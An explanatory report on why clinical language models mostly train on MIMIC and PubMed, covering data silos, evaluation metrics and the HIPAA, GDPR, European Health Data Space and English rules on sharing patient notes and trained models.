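# Data silos and privacy limits in training clinical language models across hospitals

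## What hospital data silos are and what a clinical language model learns from

A hospital data silo is a store of patient records that one institution holds and that others cannot use for training. Clinical language models are language models that developers train or adapt on patient records, chiefly the free-text notes that doctors and nurses write. Such a model can summarise a hospital stay, pick out the drugs a patient takes or estimate which patients will soon be readmitted. It needs a very large number of notes to learn these tasks, but privacy law, contracts and institutional caution keep most notes inside the hospital that produced them. Medical event models, which train on sequences of coded events such as diagnoses, tests and prescriptions rather than free text, depend on the same siloed records.

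### One hospital stay in the record

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath. A doctor examines her and writes an admission note covering her complaint, past illnesses, home medicines, the findings and the plan. The laboratory adds rows of numbers, each with a test name, unit and time. The doctor orders an antibiotic, which creates a prescription entry, and a nurse scans the barcodes on her wristband and the drug, which separately records that she received it. A radiologist writes a report on her chest X-ray. When she goes home, a doctor writes a discharge summary, a long account of the whole stay.

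Diagnosis codes are added last, and staff derive them from the notes for billing. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, trained staff read the signed notes and assign up to 39 codes per stay from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Johnson and colleagues warn researchers not to treat the order of the codes as a ranking of medical importance, since the billing department has little reason to get the order exactly right.

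A structured extract of hospital records leaves out much of what the notes contain. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) turned 300,720 discharge summaries from the Boston hospital into tables and compared them with the existing tables. The existing tables had no counterpart for physical examination findings, the patient's condition on leaving, the list of medicines to take home or the written interpretation of scans. They did include past medical history, but the notes yielded ten times as many entries. Three doctors checked samples of the extraction and found at least 92% of items correct in every section they reviewed, so extraction errors cannot explain a gap that large.

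Clinical notes and coded records overlap only partly. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025), in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, used software to extract medical concepts from the notes of 1.8 million Dutch patients, then looked for a similar coded entry for the same patient. Only 13% of the concepts in the notes had one, while 42% of the coded concepts had a match in the notes. These were family doctors' records, and the percentages depend on how similar two concepts had to be to count as a match. The ratio of note concepts to coded events also varied by illness. Visits for depression produced nearly twelve note concepts for every coded event, while visits for diabetes produced little more than one.

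The gap between notes and codes is widest for social circumstances. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues (2025) found at least one such fact (a job, a living arrangement, a smoking habit) in the notes of 95.8% of patients at Nantes University Hospital, but in the codes of only 2.8%. The figure for notes is inflated because the team chose notes that had a social history section. The low figure for codes is plausible, because *Documentation of social determinants of health for patients with type 2 diabetes* cites a study of 12 US health systems in which 2.7% of patients had any code for social needs in 2021.

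The detail that makes the notes rich also makes them hard to share. A hospital can delete the column of names from a table, but in a note a daughter's name or an employer can turn up in any sentence. De-identification means removing or altering details that could identify a patient, and one route allowed by the US privacy law HIPAA lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove. For the Boston notes, Johnson and colleagues ran two programs, one built on hand-written rules and one a neural network, and replaced whatever either flagged with three underscores. Using both lowers the risk of missing a name but removes more harmless words. Schwethelm and colleagues found that clinical terms had been removed and section headings reduced to "Discharge" and a blank, and they had to resolve 5,461 ambiguous cases by hand. Johnson and colleagues also cut the Social History section because it carried a higher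 risk of re-identification. A model trained on these notes therefore misses much of the information that the Nantes team could hardly find in codes.

### How a model learns and how researchers score it

Pretraining is the first, large-scale stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Given "patient is febrile and may have", the model predicts the next word, and its weights are adjusted based on how the prediction compares with what the doctor wrote. This process repeats billions of times. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular task or institution. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages at NYU Langone Health in New York. A family of models called Lang1 was pretrained on the health system's own notes mixed with web text, then fine-tuned on discharge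 notes labeled with whether the patient returned within 30 days.

The usual score for such a yes-or-no prediction is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gave risks of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients who were later readmitted, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who were not. Pairing each readmitted patient with each of the others gives six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly, all but 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. The one-billion-parameter version of Lang1 scored 48% on readmission after pretraining alone and 77% after fine-tuning.

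Both figures come from NYU's own patients. External validation means testing a model on patients from an institution that supplied no training data. When Jiang and colleagues tested the New York model on the Boston hospital's patients, it scored 66.4%. A copy that they fine-tuned on Boston notes scored only 67.7% on the same test, though it had about a tenth as many examples to learn from. Researchers need a local comparison like this one to judge how much performance a model lost by moving to a new hospital, because a low external score alone can make the loss look larger than it is.

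Many studies never validate their models externally. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models used in intensive care, reports that only a third of the studies had done so, mostly on public databases. AUROC often fell by 5 to 10 points in external validation.

Extraction tasks are commonly scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the proportion of extracted items that are right, with recall, the proportion of right items that the model found. If a note names ten drugs and a model lists eight, six of them correctly, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67.

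Researchers also use F1 for yes-or-no predictions, where, unlike AUROC, it depends on the risk level at which they start counting a patient as positive. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka*, which held back one hospital at a time for testing, reported an AUROC of 75.3% and an F1 of 0.638 for the same predictions.

### Why so many models learned from the same sources

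The Boston records are the field's standard material. They come from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a joint project of Beth Israel Deaconess and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its third version, MIMIC-III, holds the notes of fewer than 40,000 patients. The fourth covers 2008 to 2019, and its text collection contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV-Note*).

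To download MIMIC, which people call public, a researcher must complete a course on research with human participants and sign a data use agreement, a contract stating what a recipient may do with shared records. The licence from PhysioNet, the platform that distributes MIMIC, forbids researchers from trying to identify patients, passing on the data or using it outside scientific research. PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) has barred users in China, Russia and four other countries from certain datasets since July 2025. In a notice that September, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), PhysioNet told researchers to avoid any online model unless they can verify that the service does not retain the data, train on it or let any human read it.

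The other standard source, PubMed, is the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature and contains no patient records. A model trained on its abstracts and articles learns medical vocabulary and findings from edited prose. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical notes, by contrast, as full of incomplete sentences, private abbreviations and spelling errors.

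*The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 84 models, 50 of them language models, and found that nearly all of the 50 had been trained on MIMIC-III, PubMed or both. Roughly half had never been tested on clinical text. The few trained on private hospital records seemed to perform best, but their developers had not released them. The survey is old for this field, but in November 2025 Jiang and colleagues still described the vast majority of clinical models as confined to these two sources, and attributed this to privacy concerns.

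Convenience explains part of this. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026) says it chose MIMIC-III because the data is easy to access, which also lets others reproduce the work. The other reason is that researchers lack an alternative. *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* (2025) describes a French team that trained a model on more than 300,000 emergency notes from one hospital, found that legal and privacy constraints ruled out adding a second, and used the Boston notes for its next study. Even the German medical model in *The word and the way* was trained partly on some 330,000 Boston discharge summaries. Of the 226 studies of cancer notes that Kayira and colleagues reviewed, 71.2% used documents from a single institution and none used documents from more than one country. The most common complaint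 was restricted access.

MIMIC is also small. NYU Langone alone holds about 180 million notes, 68 times as many as MIMIC-IV-Note.

Narrow coverage is a bigger problem than size. MIMIC-III's notes come from intensive care between 2001 and 2012, so a model that learns clinical language from them learns nothing about later drugs or diseases, and very little about routine clinic visits, long-term care of chronic illness or psychiatric treatment. Its patients were mostly White, according to *A scoping review of applications of natural language processing*, and its notes are in English. MIMIC-IV also covers the emergency department and the wider hospital, but it leaves out anyone under 18 at their first visit and stops before the covid-19 pandemic.

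The newer notes have a less obvious gap. According to MIT's documentation, the collection contains only discharge summaries and radiology reports, so the admission note of the woman in the example would be missing. The writer of a discharge summary already knows the diagnosis, and Schwethelm and colleagues caution that such summaries may omit the competing hypotheses and uncertainty of the days before. A model trained on them gets far more examples of how cases turned out than of doctors who are still unsure, which prepares it poorly to help on a patient's first day.

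### Three different things called fragmentation

Writers on health data use "fragmentation" for several troubles at once, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

In the strict sense, a data silo exists because records have different owners. The data may be in perfect order, but outsiders need permission to use them, whether from a law, a contract or a hospital board.

Records also come in different formats. *eCREAM-MedCorpus A Large-Scale Corpus of Clinical Notes for Italian* (2026) reports inconsistent coding standards as well as isolated systems, but codes can be inconsistent even within one hospital. The Boston hospital changed from the ninth to the tenth edition of the ICD during the years MIMIC-IV covers, and the French team counted 207,817 of its notes with codes from the old edition and 121,344 with codes from the new. This affects medical event models most, since a model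 trained on one set of codes cannot interpret another. One workaround, described by Wornow and colleagues, is to replace each code with its description in words. Free text avoids mismatched codes, though writing habits still differ between clinicians and between hospitals.

Finally, one patient's records may be split among a hospital, a family doctor, a pharmacy and perhaps a second hospital in another city. To learn which patients had died after leaving the hospital, Johnson and colleagues had to match their records against the Massachusetts death registry by name, social security number and date of birth. De-identification removes those details, so records must be linked beforehand. Linking them afterwards is very hard. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap from 2008 to 2012, for example, but patients can't be matched between them by number because MIMIC-IV assigns each one a new random number.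 Two hospitals that pool de-identified notes therefore get more patients, but not necessarily a more complete history for any of them.

### Four responses

Hospitals can pool their records and train one model on all of them. Lawmakers and hospitals can instead restrict reuse and accept that some models will have less training data. Developers can leave the records in place and send the model to each hospital, as in federated learning, where each site trains on its own records and shares only model updates. Or a hospital can train a model on only its own notes or use a general-purpose one. The choice depends on what keeps the records apart, whether training across many hospitals gives better models, and whether anyone can identify patients from de-identified notes or a trained model.

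## What privacy law allows when patient records are used for training

Suppose three hospitals want to train one clinical language model on their discharge notes. One of the hospitals, or a company they hire, has to hold all the notes, and the finished model may later go to a hospital that contributed none. Lawyers treat three acts separately: each hospital using its own records, disclosing them to an outsider, and the outsider later passing on a model that may still contain patient information. Each act needs a legal basis, and the available bases differ between the United States, the European Union and England.

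Much of what privacy law allows depends on personal details like those in this invented note: "Ellen Marsh, 71, of Springfield, retired head of Ashby High School, came in on 3 March 2025 with pneumonia. Her daughter Ruth will collect the antibiotics."

### Routes out of the hospital under HIPAA

HIPAA's Privacy Rule applies to US hospitals, most other care providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. It protects health information that identifies a patient or that someone could reasonably use to identify one. A hospital may use or disclose this protected health information only in the ways the Rule permits, such as with the patient's signed authorisation. NIH, the US medical research agency, lists other options for researchers, including a review board's waiver, a limited data set and de-identified data. The Rule permits these disclosures but does not require them,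 so a hospital can refuse a request that meets every condition.

An authorisation names the information, the people who will disclose and receive it, and the purpose. It can cover future research if the description is clear enough for the patient to expect it. If Ellen Marsh signed one, the hospitals could train a model on her note exactly as the doctor wrote it, but they would need every other patient's signature too. Collecting signatures is routine for a study of two hundred people but close to impossible for a decade of discharge notes, because many patients have moved or died. Those who sign may also differ from those who don't. Research that uses only dead patients' records requires certain assurances from the researcher but no signatures, though those records would give a model a distorted picture of medicine because they exclude everyone who survived.

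Researchers can use records without patients' signatures if an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, or a similar privacy board grants a waiver. The board must find that the study could not practicably be done without the waiver or without identifiable information, and that the risk to privacy is minimal. Under the Privacy Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), minimal risk requires a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as the research allows, and written assurance that, with a few exceptions, nobody will reuse the information or pass it on.

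Hospitals can share unaltered notes under a waiver of patient authorisation. The required assurances about destroying identifiers and not disclosing them again suit a study that produces a table of results better than one that produces a model. Language models sometimes memorise training records in a form that someone can recover. If a model has memorised a patient's name, the researchers have not destroyed it, and they risk disclosing it again each time they share the model.

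Hospitals must also limit a disclosure under a waiver to the minimum necessary. The current US regulation, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR), bars a hospital from disclosing an entire medical record unless the purpose specifically justifies it. Developers would prefer entire records for pretraining, but a request for only discharge notes is easier to defend.

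A limited data set keeps more detail than de-identified records but less than raw ones. The hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier, such as names, street addresses and record numbers, but may leave in dates, towns and zip codes. Ellen Marsh's line would become "71, of Springfield, retired head of [removed], came in on 3 March 2025 with pneumonia. Her daughter [removed] will collect the antibiotics." The names of the school and the daughter are removed because the list also covers identifiers of the patient's employers and relatives.

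Someone who knows a patient's town could still guess who she is from a limited data set, so the law requires the recipient to sign a data use agreement. The recipient may use the data only for research, public health or health care operations. According to the eCFR, the agreement must state the permitted uses and who may receive the data. The recipient must also promise to safeguard the data, report any use outside the agreement, hold its agents to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients. For three hospitals with a common research question, this is probably the most practical route that keeps dates intact, though they must still find and remove every name in the notes.

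### De-identification by list or by expert

De-identified records fall outside the Privacy Rule altogether, and a hospital can reach that status in two ways. Under Safe Harbor it removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to relatives, employers or household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a zip code if that area holds more than 20,000 people
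- dates tied to the patient, except the year, and exact ages over 89
- telephone numbers
- fax numbers
- email addresses
- social security numbers
- medical record numbers
- health plan numbers
- account numbers
- certificate and licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers, including number plates
- device identifiers
- web addresses
- IP addresses
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints
- full-face photographs
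- any other unique number, characteristic or code

With the identifiers removed, Ellen Marsh's line reads "71, retired head of [removed], came in in 2025 with pneumonia. Her daughter will collect the antibiotics." Losing the dates may hurt a model more than losing the names, because clinicians often want to know the order and spacing of events. To preserve the intervals, the MIMIC team shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random amount.

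Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from the remaining information, which software cannot check. HHS, the US health department, gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, which identifies the patient even after the name is deleted. A record of a birth that made the news because of the unusual number of babies would fail the condition for the same reason. Knowing about published re-identification methods does not count as actual knowledge, however, and HHS does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient could use them.

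The same standard applies to free text as to tables. A hospital must remove a listed identifier wherever it appears, if it is "recognizable as an identifier". HHS gives the example of an intake note that contains only the words "Newark, NJ". The hospital may leave them in, because they could refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car crash. HHS also acknowledges in its guidance that a doctor's account of a patient's history or way of life may readily identify the patient through context. Neither the regulation nor this guidance sets an acceptable rate of missed names, so researchers have to measure how many de-identification software misses.

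Expert determination relies on judgement instead of Safe Harbor's list of identifiers. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of an "anticipated recipient" identifying a patient is very small, and must document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small" and does not require the expert to hold a particular degree. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because the outside information that someone could match against the records keeps growing. This method suits clinical notes better than Safe Harbor does. An expert can let dates stay if the recipient is one university team with no other data on the patients, and can take account of names that software is likely to miss. However, the finding depends on assumptions about the recipient, and anyone can be a recipient if a model is released to the public.

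Once a hospital has met either standard, HIPAA no longer restricts how the notes are used or shared. The three hospitals can pool the notes, train on them, sell them or publish the model without asking patients, and HHS does not require a data use agreement. Each hospital may also keep a code that links the records back to its patients, if the code is not derived from patient information and the hospital does not share how to reverse it. HHS acknowledges that some risk of identification always remains.

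### A hospital's own purposes, and its vendors

A hospital can use its own notes for "health care operations" without any of these routes. The Privacy Rule's definition includes quality assessment and improvement, staff training and general administration. It also includes creating de-identified data, so a hospital can run its de-identification software without asking patients. Quality studies qualify only if their primary purpose is not to produce generalisable knowledge. The Rule predates language models and does not mention training them, so whether training qualifies depends on its purpose. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to flag likely readmissions on its own wards can reasonably call this quality improvement. If its staff mainly want to find out whether such models work in general, the project is research and needs one of the research routes.

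This permission is of little use to three hospitals that want to pool their records. A hospital may disclose identifiable records for another hospital's quality work only if each has or had a relationship with the patient and the records concern that relationship. Ellen Marsh has been to only one of the three, so it cannot share her identifiable records with the other two under this permission. Hospitals in a formal joint arrangement can share records more freely.

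Hospitals can also combine their records through a shared contractor. HIPAA calls a company that handles protected health information on a hospital's behalf a business associate, and the company may use or share the records only as its contract and the Privacy Rule allow. One permitted service is "data aggregation", in which the company combines the records of several client hospitals for analyses that relate to those hospitals' own operations. On a plain reading, a vendor with three client hospitals could train a readmission model on their raw notes and give the model to all three. Selling that model to a fourth hospital would be much harder to justify as data aggregation.

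The vendor's easier route to a commercial product is to de-identify the records. HHS allows a business associate to do this for a hospital only if their agreement authorises it. If the agreement also lets the vendor keep the de-identified notes, the vendor can train any model on them. Without both permissions, it has to argue that improving its own product is part of its "proper management and administration", the Rule's narrow allowance for a business associate's own needs. The terms of a software contract can therefore affect the supply of training data more than a review board's decision does.

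### Records with stricter rules

Federal rules known as Part 2 give extra protection to records from specialised programmes that treat drug and alcohol problems, because a patient whose record leaks could be arrested, lose a job or lose custody of a child. A revision brought the rules closer to HIPAA, and programmes had to comply by 16 February 2026. A patient can now sign one consent covering all future treatment, payment and health care operations. A hospital that receives records under that consent may generally handle them under HIPAA's rules, except in legal proceedings against the patient. The records can be used for research with a HIPAA authorisation or waiver, and de-identification follows the HIPAA standard.

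Part 2 is hard to apply to free text. If Ellen Marsh's doctor had copied a sentence about methadone from a treatment programme's letter, that sentence might be subject to Part 2, while the same sentence taken from a conversation with her would not be. Discharge notes rarely record the source. Cautious hospitals leave out whole notes or groups of patients, and a model trained on the remainder learns less about addiction.

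HIPAA overrides weaker state privacy laws but leaves stricter ones in force. New York, for instance, has separate confidentiality rules for HIV-related information, and California requires contracts for the sale or licensing of de-identified patient data to forbid re-identification. Hospitals training a model across several states must either meet the strictest rule for every note or sort the notes by state and subject.

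According to the eCFR's text of July 2026, HIPAA's de-identification standard was last amended in 2013, long before anyone trained a large language model on clinical notes. The newer federal limit comes from national security law. The Justice Department rule behind PhysioNet's country restrictions covers bulk health data even after de-identification, so a US hospital can no longer assume that it may send de-identified notes to any country.

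### Health data and pseudonymised notes in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data, which it classes as a "special category", unless an exception applies. The organisation also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds that the GDPR requires for processing any personal data. UK law kept the same exceptions after Brexit. According to the GMC's *Confidentiality*, guidance from the UK doctors' regulator, these include medical purposes under a duty of confidentiality, public health, and scientific research.

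Training a shared model would usually fall under the research exception, which requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for patients. Member states' laws differ, with some relying on consent and others on approval by an authority. A plan that is lawful for hospitals in one country can therefore need to be redesigned for those in another.

Purpose limitation is the principle that an organisation may not reuse personal data in a way incompatible with the purpose it collected them for. Ellen Marsh's doctor wrote the note to treat her. The GDPR treats further use for scientific research as compatible if the safeguards are in place, so the principle does not by itself prevent the three hospitals from training on such notes. It is a greater obstacle for a vendor that wants to reuse the notes for a product with little claim to be research.

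The law also holds the data controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are used, responsible for that use. Three hospitals that plan one model together are likely to be joint controllers, who must agree on who informs patients and who handles their requests.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but its threshold for anonymity is higher than HIPAA's. Pseudonymised records replace direct identifiers with a code that keeps one person's entries linked. Under the GDPR, they are personal data if someone can use additional information to attribute them to a person, by any means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. When a code replaces the names in a file, a hospital in Boston may call the file de-identified, but for a hospital in Berlin it will usually still be personal data, because the Berlin hospital keeps the key that links codes to patients.

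In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU refined this in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, labelled with codes that only the Board could match to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection regulator for EU bodies, objected that the Board had not told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

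The Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying people. But it judged the duty to inform people from the Board's position when the Board collected the comments, and the Board could identify everyone. By the same reasoning, each of the three hospitals would still have to tell patients who receives their notes, even if the recipient could not identify any patient.

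The ruling helps recipients of coded tables more than recipients of notes. An outside company may be unable to identify a patient from a table of blood results labelled with a random number. But the content of a discharge note can identify someone even without the key that links the number to the patient. If the note describes a retired head teacher in Springfield, a company that can search the web has a realistic means of identifying the patient.

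In November 2025 the European Commission proposed going further. Its Digital Omnibus package would have added to the GDPR's definition of personal data that information is not personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. According to IAPP (2026), the privacy professionals' association, the Commission presented the change as taking account of the *SRB* ruling. The member states disliked the new definition, and a February 2026 draft dropped it (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

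White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported that the member states' position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, two parliamentary committees share responsibility for the file, and negotiations between the institutions could not begin until Parliament had settled its own position. Parliament had not done so by late October, and the current definition remains the law.

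The fiercest argument is about a different clause, which the Austrian privacy group noyb reads as assuming that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". In the group's statement, *AI* (2026), the campaigner Max Schrems calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". Hospital notes are partly protected from this clause because using health data requires a special-category exception as well as an ordinary legal ground such as legitimate interest. According to White, the Council also wants to allow sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. In the Commission's original version, that exception was for sensitive data that end up in a training set despite efforts to keep them out, so three hospitals that deliberately train on discharge notes would gain little from it.

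### When a trained model counts as anonymous

A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, even though it is a very large set of numbers in which no one can read a patient's name. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, reached this conclusion in Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. It said regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

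The Board set two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods are assessed by considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The developer has to supply the evidence. Regulators can look at how it chose and cleaned the training data, and whether it used a method such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the result. They can also look at how well the model resisted testers' attacks, such as attempts to make it repeat its training text or to work out whether a particular person was in the training set. A model that only a hospital's own staff can query needs less demanding tests than one that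 anybody can download.

If the model is anonymous, the three hospitals can give it to a fourth without having to comply with the GDPR. If it isn't, the model contains health data, and every transfer needs a legal basis and an exception, as a transfer of notes would. A regulator that finds the training unlawful can order the developer to delete the model. The Board left special-category data, which includes health data, out of its analysis, so hospitals must apply a general test to patient records without a worked example.

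The US has no equivalent test. The Privacy Rule does not mention trained models, so a lawyer has to decide whether the weights count as information that someone could reasonably use to identify a patient. The question hardly arises if the hospitals trained only on properly de-identified notes, but it is harder to settle if they used records obtained under a waiver of patient authorization or as a limited data set.

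### The European Health Data Space

The EU's larger response to data silos is the European Health Data Space, a regulation that entered into force in March 2025. Its rules on reusing health data for research and similar purposes apply to most kinds of data, including electronic patient records, from 26 March 2029, and to genetic data and some other categories from 2031.

Under these rules the three hospitals, or a company, would apply to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must set up. Applicants state their purpose, the data they need and the safeguards. The allowed purposes expressly include training and testing algorithms as part of scientific research. They exclude advertising and decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance. The access body normally has three months to decide on a complete application and can take another three if it extends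 the deadline.

If a permit is granted, the hospitals that hold the records must supply them. This is the biggest difference from HIPAA, under which a hospital can always refuse. An applicant can also request data from several countries through one procedure instead of negotiating with each hospital.

The access body makes the notes available only in a secure data environment, a controlled computing system in which researchers analyse records without taking them out (the regulation's term is "secure processing environment"). The body provides anonymised data unless the applicant shows that these are not enough, in which case it provides pseudonymised data. Training a language model on notes would almost certainly require pseudonymised data, and someone would still have to remove names from the text. Researchers may download only non-personal data, so they can take out a finished model only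 if it is anonymous. The model must therefore be checked against the Board's two conditions before it leaves, and it is far harder to inspect than a table of averages.

Patients can opt out of this reuse at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. The opt-out does not affect permits that the access body has already granted. Member states may override it for certain important public purposes, under strict conditions. The scheme does not replace existing national routes, and hospitals have to rely on those alone until 2029.

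### Confidentiality and data protection in England

England has two bodies of law governing patient data, while the EU has one. The UK's version of the GDPR governs personal data, and a much older common law duty makes what a patient tells a doctor confidential. Smith (2026), in *The legal framework governing access to health data for research*, stresses that meeting one does not satisfy the other. The duty of confidentiality also continues after the patient dies, whereas the GDPR protects only living people.

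Disclosing patient records normally requires the patient's consent or a basis in statute. For research without consent, the basis is usually the Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002. Researchers apply to the Health Research Authority, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group considers whether the use is justified. Many large studies depend on this route, according to Smith, but it covers only England and Wales. Scotland has a separate panel, and Northern Ireland has passed an enabling law but never made the regulations needed to put it into effect. Hospitals in Leeds and Cardiff could therefore share identifiable notes with approval, while a hospital in Belfast would generally need to ask its patients for consent.

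Since 2018, the national data opt-out has let patients in England refuse to let their confidential information be used for research and planning. It normally applies to disclosures under the Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002, so a hospital sharing records under them for training would normally have to remove those of patients who had opted out. The opt-out does not apply to anonymous data.

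Organisations disagree about when patient data counts as anonymous. In 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, confirmed that records about individuals can sometimes count as anonymous, depending on the environment as well as the data. Smith reports that some organisations now treat data in a tightly controlled secure data environment as anonymous, while others treat similar data as personal. In a project with three hospitals, two might therefore think that no further approval is needed while the third insists on it. Remote access by partners abroad can also count as an international transfer, even if no record leaves the environment.

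A hospital's NHS trust controls the discharge notes in the hospital's own system. A model that should also learn what happened before and after the stay needs family doctors' records. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each GP practice is the data controller for its registered patients. The partners decide what to share and on what terms, and they bear the legal responsibility. England has more than 6,000 practices, so a national project needs either thousands of agreements or some authority above the practices. This tension became public in 2025 in the dispute over Foresight, a medical event model trained on national records.

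### What the Health Bill would change

The Health Bill of 2026 would create a single patient record for England, joining GP, hospital and social care information. The bill leaves most of the detail to later regulations. Hill Dickinson's *The Single Patient Record* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the regulations could compel organisations to share data with the record, fine those that refuse, and set aside the duty of confidentiality for uses within the record's rules. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

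The government's fact sheet on the record, *Health Bill* (2026), states that the bill creates no new legal gateway for research or planning. The record could supply data for these purposes only where a separate legal basis already exists, such as the 2002 Regulations. The three hospitals would therefore need the same approvals to train models as they do now.

The bill could still change who gives permission. Pulse's *DHSC set to become data controller for GP data* reported in June 2026 that GPs would remain controllers of their local records, while the Department of Health and Social Care would probably become a controller of data in the single record. The department told Pulse that practices would not be liable for onward sharing from the record, for example with researchers. If the department does become a controller, a developer with a valid legal basis could approach it instead of thousands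 of practices. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, wants assurance that GPs will keep their oversight. A separate part of the bill, described in a second fact sheet also titled *Health Bill* (2026), would concentrate these decisions further by moving NHS England's data functions to the health secretary.

How much this matters for training depends on how the record is built, which the government has not settled. The health secretary has described it as a set of links that leaves data where they are, according to Hill Dickinson. The British Medical Association told Pulse that it was unclear whether the scheme would instead duplicate whole records under government control. Links that fetch one patient's notes for one doctor are of little use for training. A central copy could become the largest collection of linked records in the country, and the existing research routes would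 then give access to far more valuable data. Understanding Patient Data, a group that works on public trust in health data, expects people to worry about AI and commercial access to the record, even though the bill grants no new powers for either.

Another law firm, Hempsons, reads the bill in *Single patient record* as freeing the record's operator from the duty of confidentiality, but probably not the hospitals and practices that supply the data, if they remain data controllers. Providers that must share data and may still be held responsible for the consequences have little reason to become more relaxed about other requests.

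The government introduced the Health Bill on 14 May 2026 and the Commons committee finished with it on 16 July, according to UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026). Its last Commons stages were scheduled for 7 and 8 September, and its second reading in the Lords for 13 October. It is now at committee stage in the House of Lords, for which The Health Foundation published its *Briefing* (2026) on 26 October. The bill has not become law, and on 1 December PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) was still calling for safeguards in the bill's text.

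### The routes compared

In the table, "anonymous" means the model meets the European Data Protection Board's conditions for anonymity or, in England, counts as anonymous under the UK regulator's similar approach. The entries on trained models under HIPAA are interpretations of general rules.

| Place | Route | Can free-text notes realistically pass? | May the trained model leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
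| US | Patient authorisation | Yes, unaltered, but only for patients who sign | Yes, within the terms of the form |
| US | Review board waiver | Yes, unaltered, if the board accepts the need | Doubtful if anyone could recover patient details from it |
| US | Limited data set | Yes, without names and other direct identifiers; dates and towns may stay | To recipients the agreement allows; more widely only if it reveals no protected information |
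| US | Safe Harbor | Yes, but the hospital must find every listed identifier in the text | Yes |
| US | Expert determination | Yes, often with more detail than Safe Harbor allows | Yes, if the expert considered those recipients |
| US | Hospital's own operations | Yes, unaltered, for that hospital's purposes | Doubtful, unless it reveals no protected information |
| US | Business associate | Yes, unaltered, for the client hospitals' operations | To the client hospitals; a wider product usually needs de-identified notes |
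| EU | Explicit consent | Yes, for patients who agree | Freely if anonymous; otherwise within the consent |
| EU | Research exception | Depends on national law; usually pseudonymised | Freely only if anonymous |
| EU | Health Data Space permit, from March 2029 | Probably, pseudonymised and inside a secure environment | Only if anonymous |
| England | Consent | Yes, for patients who agree | Freely if anonymous; otherwise within the consent |
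| England | Approval under the 2002 Regulations | Yes, minus patients who opted out | Freely only if anonymous |
| England | Anonymous data in a secure environment | Difficult, since the text itself can identify people | Only if anonymous and the environment's operator agrees |
| England | Single patient record, if the bill passes | Only through an existing route | As for that route |

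## The case for pooling records from many hospitals

A single hospital may treat only a few dozen people with an uncommon disease, which gives a model few examples to learn from. The hospital also tends to treat them by its own protocols, so its records contain little about similar patients who got different care elsewhere. Supporters of pooling also argue that models improve predictably as they train on more data. If better models would help doctors, patients are worse off for every year the records stay separate.

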